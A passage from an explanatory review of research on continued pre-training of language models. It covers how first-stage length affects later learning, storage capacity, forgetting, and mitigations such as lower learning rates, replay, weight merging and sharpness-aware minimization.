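Training on ten times as much code therefore removes about 14% of the reducible loss (the part above *E*) in the shorter-trained model and 12% in the longer-trained one. The longer-trained model would gain less in absolute terms even if α₃ were zero, because it starts with less reducible loss. Saturation slows its learning further.

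### How the formula compared with its rivals

Liew and Kato tested three close alternatives. One dropped α₃. An additive formula had a separate term for each stage, so the gain from new text didn't depend on the first stage. In a hybrid formula, which Barnett (2024) had studied in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, the first stage could change the size of the gain but not the exponent.

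To compare them, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted its loss from the others. These are the typical errors for the 0.1-billion-parameter model:

| Second stage | With α₃ | Without α₃ | Hybrid | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.0016 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0039 |
| Mathematics | 0.0017 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0074 |
| With 25% replay | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 | 0.0046 |
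| Starting before learning-rate decay | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0043 |

The hybrid and additive formulas have as many adjustable constants as the most accurate formula, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its lower error. A fourth alternative, which pooled the two stages into one total number of tokens, did far worse, with errors above 0.02. The models in the last row of the table entered the second stage with their learning rate still high, so re-warming is an unlikely cause of saturation.

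For code, including α₃ reduces the typical error by only 0.0005, less than the variation of about 0.0013 between repeat runs of a small model with different random seeds. The results for mathematics and replay are more convincing.

Another weakness is that Liew and Kato used the same peak learning rate regardless of how long the first stage was. They tried a low constant rate on one model and got a worse result, but did not search for the best rate for each first-stage length. If models trained for longer have sharper loss landscapes and need smaller steps, some of the saturation could come from a rate that was too high for them.

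### When does a longer first stage stop helping?

Taking the logarithm of the reducible loss shows how the two stages interact:

$$\log(L-E) = \log A - \alpha_1\log D_1 - \alpha_2\log D_2 + \alpha_3\log D_1\log D_2$$

Increasing log *D*₁ by one unit changes the right-hand side by −α₁ + α₃ log *D*₂. A longer first stage therefore lowers the final loss only while this is negative:

$$D_2 < e^{\alpha_1/\alpha_3}$$

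Beyond that amount of new text, the slower learning outweighs the head start, and the longer-trained model ends up worse on the new text. For code, the threshold is e^(0.106/0.004), or about 320 billion tokens. The formula gives these differences between the two models in the earlier calculation:

| Code tokens in the second stage | Reducible loss of the longer-trained model |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5% lower |
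| 9 billion | 3% lower |
| 100 billion | 1% lower |
| 320 billion | equal |
| 1 trillion | 1% higher |

The 0.1-billion-parameter models were trained on at most about 9 billion tokens in each stage, so the last three rows are extrapolations. Within the tested range, the fitted formula always predicts that the longer-trained model does better. Similarly, Barnett found that more pre-training smoothly lowered the final loss on every dataset he tried except a house cat genome.

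The threshold is very uncertain because the published constants are rounded. An α₃ of 0.004 could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, which puts the threshold for code anywhere between 17 billion and 14 trillion tokens. For mathematics, the same calculation gives about 10²⁵ tokens, far more text than exists. With replay it gives only 17 billion, less than twice the tested range. Because α₃ is in an exponent, a small error in it changes the result enormously, so developers can't use these figures to predict when a reversal would occur.

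The first stages were also short by current standards. Nine billion tokens is about 94 per parameter for this model, compared with 1,875 for Llama-3-8B.

### Very large second stages

Liew and Kato looked for the reversal directly using model growth. They doubled a model's size by stacking a second copy of its layers on top, then trained the larger model on more web text. The same formula fitted these runs.

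The researchers trained one small model, grown from 15 to 30 million parameters, on up to 28 billion second-stage tokens. After 18 billion of those tokens, the version with the longest first stage had a loss 0.008 higher than the version with the shortest, but after 28 billion its loss was 0.002 lower. The estimated noise was 0.004 to 0.006, and the researchers made no strong claim that the order had reversed.

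Results for a model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters were steadier. After 148 billion second-stage tokens, a first stage of 74 billion tokens still gave a loss 0.008 lower than a first stage of 9 billion tokens. By 258 billion second-stage tokens, the advantage had halved to 0.004 but had not reversed.

At these budgets, the loss also fell more slowly than the formula predicts. A version of the formula that caps the useful amount of second-stage text fitted better, and if the cap is low enough, the curves flatten before they cross. Liew and Kato conclude that any crossing lies beyond the budgets they could run, where random variation would probably hide it.

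### What could cause the slowdown?

The researchers checked several signs that earlier work had linked to loss of plasticity. Neither the size of the weights nor the unevenness of the training curves showed a clear trend with the length of the first stage. Sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, showed some correlation on code and mathematics but none on the original web text. The researchers call the overall trend unclear.

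Only the size of the gradients changed consistently, but the appendix on model growth is inconsistent about the direction of the change. Gradients are smaller in longer-trained models according to the text, but larger according to the chart's caption. The direction matters because small gradients would suggest a slope too shallow to guide training much, while large ones could be a sign of overshooting.

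In 2025, Liew and Kato knew of no theory that explained why the exponent shrinks. Their revised paper includes a toy model, in which text consists of separate features and a model learns each one the first time it meets it. The loss after *D* examples is then proportional to the chance of meeting a feature it hasn't seen:

$$L \propto \sum_k P(k)\,\big(1-P(k)\big)^{D}$$

If the *k*-th most common feature has frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+α), the loss falls roughly as *D*^−α when α is small. The toy model gets such frequencies by placing the features on a tree, where the probability of reaching depth *d* falls as e^(−λ*d*). If every branch splits into *b* more, there are *b*^*d* features at depth *d*, and α equals λ/log *b*. When the tree has more branches or the probability falls more slowly with depth, more of the text is in rare features, so learning takes longer.

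Under this picture, saturation could arise simply because the model already learned the common features of the new text during pre-training. Its loss starts lower but falls more slowly, since the first billions of new tokens mostly repeat those features. A shorter-trained model learns them during the second stage and gradually catches up. It never overtakes the longer-trained model, though, because under this picture, having learned more features at the start can't raise the loss. Slower gains alone are therefore weak evidence that long pre-training does lasting damage to a model's ability to learn.

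### When to start from scratch

Liew and Kato fitted a second formula to models trained only on code, which let them estimate when pre-training stops being worth reusing. They calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens would fall behind a new model of the same size once both had been trained on more than 300 billion tokens of code.

The published constants don't reproduce that figure. With the printed α₃ of 0.001 for this fit, the pre-trained model stays ahead no matter how much code both models are trained on. A crossing near 300 billion tokens requires an α₃ of about 0.0015, the upper limit of what could round to 0.001. The estimate also extrapolates from models about a seventh of the size, whose first stage of training used at most 74 billion tokens.

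Even if the figure is right, the comparison measures only the loss on code. A model trained on code alone would lack most of what the other model learned from 10 trillion tokens of web text, and a developer who also wanted that knowledge would have to repeat the web training. Starting from an earlier checkpoint would take less compute, and Liew and Kato urge developers to publish these checkpoints because they may be more useful for further training than the final model.

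### Long documents give a different result

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, found no such slowdown when they trained models to use long documents. They first gave models of five sizes ordinary pre-training on 90 to 450 tokens per parameter, in passages of about 4,000 tokens. They then trained the models on another 10 to 50 tokens per parameter, in passages of about 32,000 tokens.

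An additive formula worked best, so a given amount of long text brought the same gain however long the first stage was. Fitted to the four smaller model sizes, it predicted the loss of the largest with an average error of 1.7%. On code and mathematics, this kind of formula had the largest errors of the four formulas in the earlier table. Most of the first stages here were longer, relative to model size, than those Liew and Kato used for code and mathematics.

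Qiao and colleagues also tried a formula that linked the two token budgets. Its average error was slightly lower in one of four tests, at 1.6%, but much higher in another, at 4.6% compared with 0.7%. They did not try the formula with α₃, and they caution that their results don't rule out other kinds of interaction.

The difference may come from what the team measured. Their loss covered only the 1.4% of tokens that are easy to predict with the whole document but hard with just the nearest 4,000 tokens. Pre-training on short passages can't teach a model to use such distant text, so even after the longest first stage, the model still had almost all of that skill to learn. Code and mathematics overlap much more with ordinary web pages, which often contain both.

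### Can a model be both fragile and slow to learn?

Rofin and colleagues describe heavily trained models as more plastic, based on how far the models' internal features moved and how much the models forgot. This seems to contradict the points above, but those measures don't capture how much the models learned. As in the earlier example with one weight, a sharper model can change a lot at each step and still gain little from the new text.

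Liew and Kato did not report how much web-text ability their models lost, and Rofin and colleagues did not test how well their models handled unseen instructions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured both learning and forgetting in the same models in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*.

Researchers trained OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented people, places and events. Each paragraph appeared ten times. They used 1,950 test sentences to measure how much the model's probability for the invented facts had risen, and six general benchmarks to measure forgetting. Checkpoints from later in pre-training learned less of the new material and forgot more of the old.

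Kim and colleagues link both problems to a narrowing in how the model uses its weights. Part of each layer works like a memory, adding up stored vectors in proportions that depend on the input. The team averaged these proportions over many texts and computed their entropy, which is high when the model draws on many vectors about equally:

> Four vectors used equally: entropy = log 4 ≈ 1.39
> One vector used 97% of the time, the others 1% each: entropy ≈ 0.17

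This entropy fell throughout pre-training in both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. The team argues that new facts then have to overwrite the few vectors in heavy use, which makes the facts harder to store and damages the knowledge already there. To test this, they made the little-used vectors of the final checkpoint more active before training it further. The modified checkpoint learned more and forgot less, but it still did worse than an earlier checkpoint with the same entropy, so the fall in entropy can be only part of the cause.

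They recommend checkpoints from about halfway through pre-training as the best compromise for adding new knowledge. For OLMo-1B, that is roughly 1.5 trillion tokens, well before the 2.5 trillion at which its fine-tuned scores began to fall. However, the checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, and in the main experiments they trained all of them further at a rate of 0.0004. The last checkpoint had the lowest rate, so its rate increased the most, which could have made it both learn less and forget more.

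## Is a heavily trained model simply full?

A network of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information. If long pre-training uses up that space, the model has to overwrite something to learn anything new. This would explain why longer-trained models forget more and learn more slowly. Rofin and colleagues mention this idea as an alternative to their own explanation. In their description, the better a model of fixed size fits its original text, the more of that fit it must give up to fit new data.

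### How much can a model store?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with birth dates, universities, employers and other details drawn at random. Random details have a known information content. A birth date with 67,200 possible values carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, and one person's details come to about 48 bits. From each model's loss, the researchers calculated how much it must have stored. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes and shapes of network. For a model with 1 billion parameters:

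> 1 billion parameters × 2 bits = 2 billion bits
> 2 billion bits ÷ 8 = 250 million bytes, or 250 megabytes

That is room for about 40 million of these people, in a model whose weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model needs only 100 bits to encode it, the weights must hold the other 604 bits. As the number of strings increased, the total stored in the weights rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes for a 1-billion-parameter model.

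Both figures depend on the training. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and the figure fell to 1 bit with 100 appearances. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because gradient descent may not find the best weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test on another small transformer.

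*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that a 2.2-million-parameter model already trained on Wikipedia text could store as many random strings as a new model (3.95 bits). Earlier training therefore doesn't stop a model from storing more, though the test measured only the new strings and not how much the model retained of what it had learned from Wikipedia.

The learning rate can also lower the measured amount a model stores. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained models whose main weights could take only three values. With 25 million parameters and cosine decay, these models ended up storing 9% as much as ordinary ones. They had stored far more earlier in training and lost it as the learning rate fell, so the final amount understated how much they could store. Holding the rate at its peak until the last 10% of training raised the final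 amount 2.7 times. The collapse occurred only under a heavy load of facts, so the load and the learning rate acted together.

### What the estimates leave out

These tests measure how many arbitrary details a model can hold, but not how much space it needs for grammar, reasoning or style. Nobody knows how a real model divides its weights between such patterns and individual facts.

It is also hard to say when ordinary text would fill a model. By the loss formula given earlier, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens still has a loss of about 2.2 on general text, or roughly 3 bits per token. With a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize the unpredictable part of only about one token per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on far more, 20 tokens per parameter, and is not generally considered over-trained.

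Every modern base model therefore passes this limit very early in training and keeps improving for trillions of tokens. Morris and colleagues saw why when they repeated their test on real text. Small models memorized individual passages until they ran out of space, then began to replace those details with patterns that also helped on unseen text.

A useful definition of a full model is one that can no longer get better at new text without getting worse at the old, however carefully the developer trains it. A model that has read more than it can memorize is not necessarily full in this sense.

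### Separating lack of room from careless training

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested for fullness in this sense by training a 6-million-parameter model on English and Spanish together until it stopped improving. They repeated this with different proportions of Spanish, and no mixture gave a low loss in both languages. There was no second stage of training to overwrite the first, so the result suggests that the model lacked the capacity to learn both languages well.

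The team then fine-tuned two models of this size on Spanish. One had 20 tokens of pre-training per parameter and the other had 17,000, about 100 billion tokens in all. To protect their English, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

The replay term uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities on old text have moved from those of a frozen copy. A larger λ protects the old abilities more strongly. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English, and how much worse depended on λ.

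The old text in this experiment came from the model itself. A language model can generate samples of the kind of text it was trained on, so a developer without the original data can have the frozen copy write a substitute. If π is the frozen model and *p* the model in training, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(x) - \log p(x)\big] = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[-\log p(x)\big]$$

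The left side is the KL penalty, and the last term is the ordinary next-token loss on generated text. Training on the generated text therefore has the same effect, on average, as the penalty. The penalty is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of every possible token, not just the one the frozen copy sampled.

Marek and colleagues found that replaying generated text worked about as well as replaying real text. A 2-million-parameter model learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Without replay, it lost each skill as it learned the next, but it kept all four when generated text was replayed. In a 205-million-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics, the KL penalty gave the least forgetting with either kind of replay text. An adapter learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

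To find out what causes the remaining forgetting, the team varied one thing at a time:

| What varied | What stayed the same | What reduced forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Length of pre-training | Model size, target loss in Spanish | Shorter pre-training |
| Model size | Loss before fine-tuning, target loss in Spanish | A larger model |
| Learning rates | Model size, loss before fine-tuning, final loss in Spanish | A higher rate in pre-training, a lower one in fine-tuning |
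| Replay | Model and new text | Adding the KL penalty |

With a weak penalty, every model reached the target in Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models hadn't reached the target after 100 passes through the data. The learning rates mattered both with and without replay. In a separate set of runs on mathematics, replay reduced forgetting much more than a larger model did.

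Marek and colleagues conclude that capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, and that any further forgetting depends on the training. Their evidence for the minimum comes from very small models, mostly under 46 million parameters, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and loss without measuring it directly. They also generally used cosine decay, so some of the extra forgetting in the longer-trained models could come from sharpness. The joint training on English and Spanish doesn't have this problem with sharpness.

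Their only test on a billion-parameter model suggests that it still had room to learn. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose base model was trained on about 7,260 tokens per parameter. The new data was about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The model produced plausible replay text when given only the marker that opens a document, including a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. With the KL penalty, it learned Verilog with almost no drop in its average on three general benchmarks. But Verilog is a small addition, and an average over three benchmarks could miss some losses.

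Text from another model's training set worked equally well with the KL penalty. Ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model was learning a second new kind of text.

### Equal learning, unequal forgetting

Lack of room is not the whole cause of forgetting, because models of the same size that learn the new data equally well can forget different amounts. The learning-rate results in the table show this, as do those of Rofin and colleagues on four models of about 1 billion parameters. Watts and colleagues also cut forgetting by up to 80% by pre-training models towards flatter regions of the loss landscape, at the same model size, token budget and loss on the new data.

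How much a model forgets also depends on the optimizer. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pre-trained one GPT-2-small model with AdamW and another with Muon, then fine-tuned both on maths, instructions and code. At equal performance on the new task, each model forgot least when fine-tuned with the optimizer used in its pre-training. Models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale the steps for each weight, learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more. In Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning with AdamW likewise gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than Muon or adapters.

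*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) also compares optimizers at the same fine-tuning loss. With Pythia-70M, the average loss on web text ended at 3.81 with AdamW and about 4.10 with Muon-based methods.

Some optimizers may pack information more tightly during pre-training and so leave more room, which might explain differences between base models. It would not explain differences between copies of the same base model, because they start with identical weights and therefore have the same room.

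The optimizer also matters in models that can hardly be full. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, AdamW overtook Muon on a maths dataset in 600-million-parameter models at only 10 tokens per parameter, half the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

The timing of the damage also counts against the capacity account. SmolLM3's forgetting jumped when its learning rate began to fall, after trillions of tokens at a constant rate. If the model had been gradually filling up, its forgetting should have increased steadily.

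### Forgotten facts that come back

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on documents about invented people and tracked its recall of facts it had known beforehand. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It then recovered as the model learned them, although the old facts never appeared in the training text, and later declined slowly. The recovery suggests that the initial collapse wasn't caused by new facts overwriting old ones, because overwritten facts shouldn't return without being taught again.

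Their explanation is that the new facts have a lot in common, so the first training steps push the model's internal states in one shared direction, towards the new answers. This masks the old answers without erasing them. The network also rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large shared shift shrinks the differences between facts. For the model to tell the new people apart, training eventually has to reverse the shift, which makes the old facts readable again.

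To check this, Palit and colleagues removed the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, but removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, the old facts never recovered during training, but removing the strongest direction still brought most of them back. It did not remove the slow later decline, which lack of room could help explain.

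O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found that a model can forget severely after learning very little new information. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model by the end answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

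Twenty sentences carry perhaps a few thousand bits, and this model can store 8 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Even a full model should lose only about as much information as it gains. The varied examples contained more text, so if lack of room caused the forgetting, they should have caused more of it, but they caused less.

In a follow-up, retention depended on how the researchers taught the later facts. Accuracy on the original fact was 8–9% when the later facts were taught as repeated statements and 44–48% when they were taught through varied examples, regardless of how the original had been taught. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, traces of it remained in the weights, and the original statement typically kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained from training.

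### Where lack of room may still matter

Very small models trained for a very long time are the most likely to be full. A few released models were trained on at least as many tokens per parameter as the model in which Marek and colleagues saw a direct trade-off. Qwen2-0.5B, for example, was trained on about 24,000 tokens per parameter, against 17,000 in their experiment. But Qwen2-0.5B is about 80 times larger than their model, and the same ratio may not make both models equally full. A larger model at the same ratio is trained on more text, much of which repeats facts and patterns from earlier in training, so it is probably less full.

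OLMo-2-7B showed no reversal, which fits this, but it had also received far less training for its size. Springer and colleagues expect that efforts to make models smaller will worsen the problem.

Small models can also be limited by their width. A network computes the scores for every token in its vocabulary from one list of numbers, and a short list can't represent all the combinations of scores that real text requires. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) links this limit to a drop in performance, followed by a plateau, in models whose lists have fewer than about 1,000 numbers. The drop occurs late in the initial pre-training, before any continued pre-training begins.

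Continued pre-training brings far more new information than fine-tuning, so it should reach a storage limit sooner. The AstroSage text had 3.3 billion tokens, averaging about 3 bits each that the model couldn't predict, or about 10 billion bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 16 billion bits. But the model probably memorized only a small part of the text, because it was trained on it only twice, and Allen-Zhu and Li needed 100 exposures to store 1 bit per parameter.

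A more direct test for large models is to compare a further-trained model with one of the same size trained on the old and new text together. If the two perform equally well, the second stage has caused no loss beyond what limited capacity would cause anyway. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed and trained with replay matched jointly trained models at 405 million and 10 billion parameters. None of these studies includes this comparison for a billion-parameter model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

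## What reduces the damage?

Most of the models in these studies probably still had room to learn, so how developers train them should affect the damage. Someone who adapts a published model can change only the continued pre-training, while a developer who trains a base model can also change the original pre-training.

### Smaller learning rates

Lower learning rates reduce forgetting but can also limit learning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured how much learning a developer has to give up. They reproduced fine-tuning settings that had caused severe forgetting in two earlier papers, then lowered the learning rate to between a fifth and a tenth and used smaller batches. All the models were instruction-tuned versions, and the changes below are in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

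| Model | New task | New-task gain, higher rate | New-task gain, lower rate | Old abilities, higher rate | Old abilities, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU exam questions | 9.3 | 12.1 | −33.0 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | 22.6 | 18.2 | −25.9 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU exam questions | 4.3 | 6.2 | −24.0 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Following instructions | 26.3 | 24.6 | −20.8 | −3.9 |
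| Qwen2.5-7B | Using software tools | 26.1 | 25.1 | −10.7 | −1.4 |

On the MMLU questions, the lower learning rate gave a larger gain and less forgetting. Even Llama-3.2-1B, the most heavily trained model here, lost less than 4 points at the lower rate. According to Joshi and colleagues, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had already found that smaller learning rates can protect general abilities while keeping comparable performance on the new task.

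Joshi and colleagues also ran a fuller search on Qwen2.5-7B, with seven learning rates and three batch sizes. The new tasks were chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the American bar exam. For old abilities, the team averaged nine categories, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. They treated a drop of more than 2 points as mild forgetting and more than 12 as catastrophic. The last column shows how much the model could still gain when they allowed a drop of at most 2 points:

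| New task | Gain when tuned for the new task alone | Gain with a drop of at most 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 25.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 7.3 |

The limit ruled out little of the gain in chemistry and tool use, but most of the gain on the bar exam. The bar exam settings that gained 23.3 points lowered the old abilities by 9.9 points on average, and the maths score fell from 72% to 53%. A more elaborate method gained 26.7 points with a drop of 5.4. In that method, the model trains on answers it writes itself, guided by a copy that has the correct answer in its prompt. The method costs about 1.3 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, including testing.

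The results were similar for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study. When the team chose settings for both learning and retention, the model gained 26.5 points in chemistry, 7.6 in tool use and 19.9 on the bar exam. Its scores on existing abilities fell by 1.3, 1.6 and 5.3 points.

Most of the forgetting was in tasks where the model writes something, such as code or worked solutions. At the highest learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B lost 20–49 points on these tasks but only 3–8 on multiple-choice tests. A developer who checks only multiple-choice tests could miss most of the damage.

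The main drawback is the extra runs needed to find a good learning rate. The full search took 21 combinations of settings per task, each tested on both old and new abilities. A simpler search started at the smallest batch size and lowered the learning rate whenever old abilities fell by more than 2 points. It needed only four combinations, and found the best settings for chemistry and tool use but not for the bar exam.

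Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that could replace testing old abilities, but found none. Neither the new-task loss nor the distance the weights had moved clearly separated the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the rest. Distance alone is therefore not enough to predict the damage, which fits the earlier point that direction matters too.

Each of the three tasks in the search had fewer than 5,000 training examples. A model has far more to learn in continued pre-training, so a low learning rate may limit learning more there. In the study of recent web pages by Öncel and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.2-1B kept its general scores at a very low learning rate but learned almost nothing.

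### Replay

If a developer spends a share ρ of the training steps on replayed text and the model is still to see all the new text, the run needs

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

times as many steps. With 200 million new tokens, 20% replay brings the total to 250 million and 50% replay brings it to 400 million.

Developers rarely publish their original training text, so most people have to use a substitute. They can use similar public text or, as Marek and colleagues found, text generated by the model itself.

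The *EvoLM* experiments suggested, with noisy results, that replay could help with the new skill even though it takes up steps that could have gone to new text. Kotha and Liang (2026) tested this more carefully in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. Each run used 4 billion tokens in total, so any replay in the second stage shortened the first.

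Ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much new instruction text to reach the same loss as fine-tuning with the best share of replay. The figure was 1.49 for maths and 1.09 for code. The original web text contained almost no code, and the models tolerated less replay when learning it.

Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. Training is unstable for the first few steps after the switch to new text, and replay slightly reduces this instability. A model can also overfit a small dataset, and the additional text may make that less likely. Replay helped less when some of the new text had already appeared in the first stage, and it did not help at all when three quarters of the code had appeared there.

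Kotha and Liang also tried replay on Llama 3.1 8B models. Mixing general instructions into web-navigation training raised accuracy by up to 4.5% from 32.9%. When they continued pre-training on 200 million tokens of Basque, they replayed a public imitation of Llama's unpublished training text, and accuracy on a Basque reasoning test rose by up to 2%. They measured only the new task, so their results show that replay need not slow learning the new task. The evidence that replay protects old abilities comes from the earlier work by Ibrahim, Bethune and their colleagues.

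### Merging old and new weights

After the second stage, a developer can move the model partway back towards its original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

With α at 1, this gives the further-trained model, and with α at 0 it gives the original.

The curvature formula from earlier suggests why this can work. Suppose the loss on old text is lowest at the old weights, the loss on new text is lowest at the new weights, and both rise with the square of the distance. The merged model is then α of the way from the old weights, so it keeps α² of the forgetting. It is 1 − α of the way from the new weights, so it gives up (1 − α)² of the learning:

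| α | Share of the forgetting that remains | Share of the learning that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 44% |

Moving the weights halfway back to those of the base model removes three quarters of the damage but only a quarter of the benefit. Real losses don't follow this pattern exactly, so developers have to test several values of α.

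Merging needs almost no computation and only a copy of the old weights. The merged German medical models recovered most of the maths ability they had lost. The AstroSage models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, were merged with Meta's chat model instead of the original base model, so some of what they recovered came from Meta's chat training.

Kotha and Liang point out that replay and merging are similar in spirit, since replay averages the data and merging averages the weights. A developer can use both, because merging happens after training.

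### A recipe from 2024

Before the debate about over-training began, a team at Nvidia had already published a recipe for training a finished model further. Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, started from a model with 15 billion parameters that had been through 8 trillion tokens, or about 530 per parameter. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Start at the learning rate where pre-training ended, 0.000045, and lower it along a cosine curve to a hundredth of that.
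2. Begin with text from the original sources, but give more weight to the better ones.
3. When the rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, switch to a mixture that adds questions with answers and favours subjects where the model is weak.

After 300 billion tokens, the model's average on four tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and multilingual maths rose from 48.9 to 56.1. Further training on only the original mixture, with a similar schedule, raised it to 51.5. The timing of the switch mattered, since using the second mixture from the start gave 52.8. Extending the run to a trillion tokens added less than a point.

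Parmar and colleagues found that any re-warming of the learning rate lowered the scores, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found re-warming necessary. The results probably differ because Ibrahim and colleagues moved to a new dataset, while almost all the text in Parmar and colleagues' Nvidia run came from sources the model had already been trained on. Only 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers were new. The run shows that a fairly heavily trained model can keep improving when trained on familiar material, but not how well it would keep its abilities when trained on a new language or specialist subject.

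### Starting before the learning rate falls

Re-warming is unnecessary if the second stage begins while the learning rate is still high. In another set of experiments, Kotha and Liang used a single schedule for both stages and put the new text at the end, where the rate fell over the last 10% of training. Compared with their ordinary fine-tuning, this raised data efficiency by a factor of 2.8 for instructions, 6.4 for maths and 9.9 for code. They think this worked mainly because the optimizer kept its running averages of past gradients and the rate didn't have to rise again.

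They urge developers to publish the model and these averages from just before the decay. This would take developers little effort, but people who adapt a model can't produce these versions themselves. The comparison again covers only the new task, and the models had just 150 million parameters. The nearest evidence on old abilities comes from Yano and colleagues, whose models had higher average scores after fine-tuning when they were pre-trained without any decay.

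### Sharpness-aware pre-training

A developer can also aim for flatness directly during pre-training. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient *g* at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ uphill, in the direction of the gradient: θ̃ = θ + ρ*g*/‖*g*‖. (This ρ is a distance, unrelated to the replay share.)
3. Compute the gradient again at this higher point.
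4. Return to the original weights and apply the second gradient there: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ̃).

There is no slope at the floor of a valley, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer a flat valley to a sharp one with an equally low floor. A short distance uphill, the slope is steeper in the sharp valley, and the second gradient reflects this difference. For a short move it is approximately

$$\nabla L(\tilde\theta) \approx g + \rho\,\frac{Hg}{\lVert g\rVert} = \nabla\big(L + \rho\,\lVert g\rVert\big)$$

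where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives from earlier. So each step lowers the loss plus a penalty for steep slopes. In real training, the gradient from each small batch is noisy and never quite reaches zero. The penalty therefore keeps acting near the bottom of a valley, where it is larger if the sides are steep.

Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW on models of 20 to 150 million parameters. In the 60-million-parameter model, pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on general text by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with AdamW, although both versions learned the code equally well. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were similar to or slightly worse than the AdamW models.

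SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Watts and colleagues therefore also tried using it only for the last 10% of the run, while the learning rate was falling. This kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation.

The team then trained OLMo-2-1B, already pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, on a further 50 billion, using SAM for one copy and AdamW for the other. SAM's extra computation was only about 1% of that used in the original training. Before fine-tuning, the SAM copy averaged 42.9 on ten benchmarks and the AdamW copy averaged 43.2. The SAM copy forgot 31% less than the AdamW copy after fine-tuning on MetaMath, 22% less after fine-tuning on a second maths dataset and 35% less after fine-tuning on the Tülu-3 instructions. The results section describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets, but the conclusion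 reports no improvement on the fourth, MusicPile.

In the 60-million-parameter models, SAM helped most on code and MusicPile and least on Tülu-3. At 1 billion parameters, it helped most on Tülu-3 and not at all on MusicPile. Results from the small models are therefore a poor predictor of which kinds of new text SAM will help with in larger ones.

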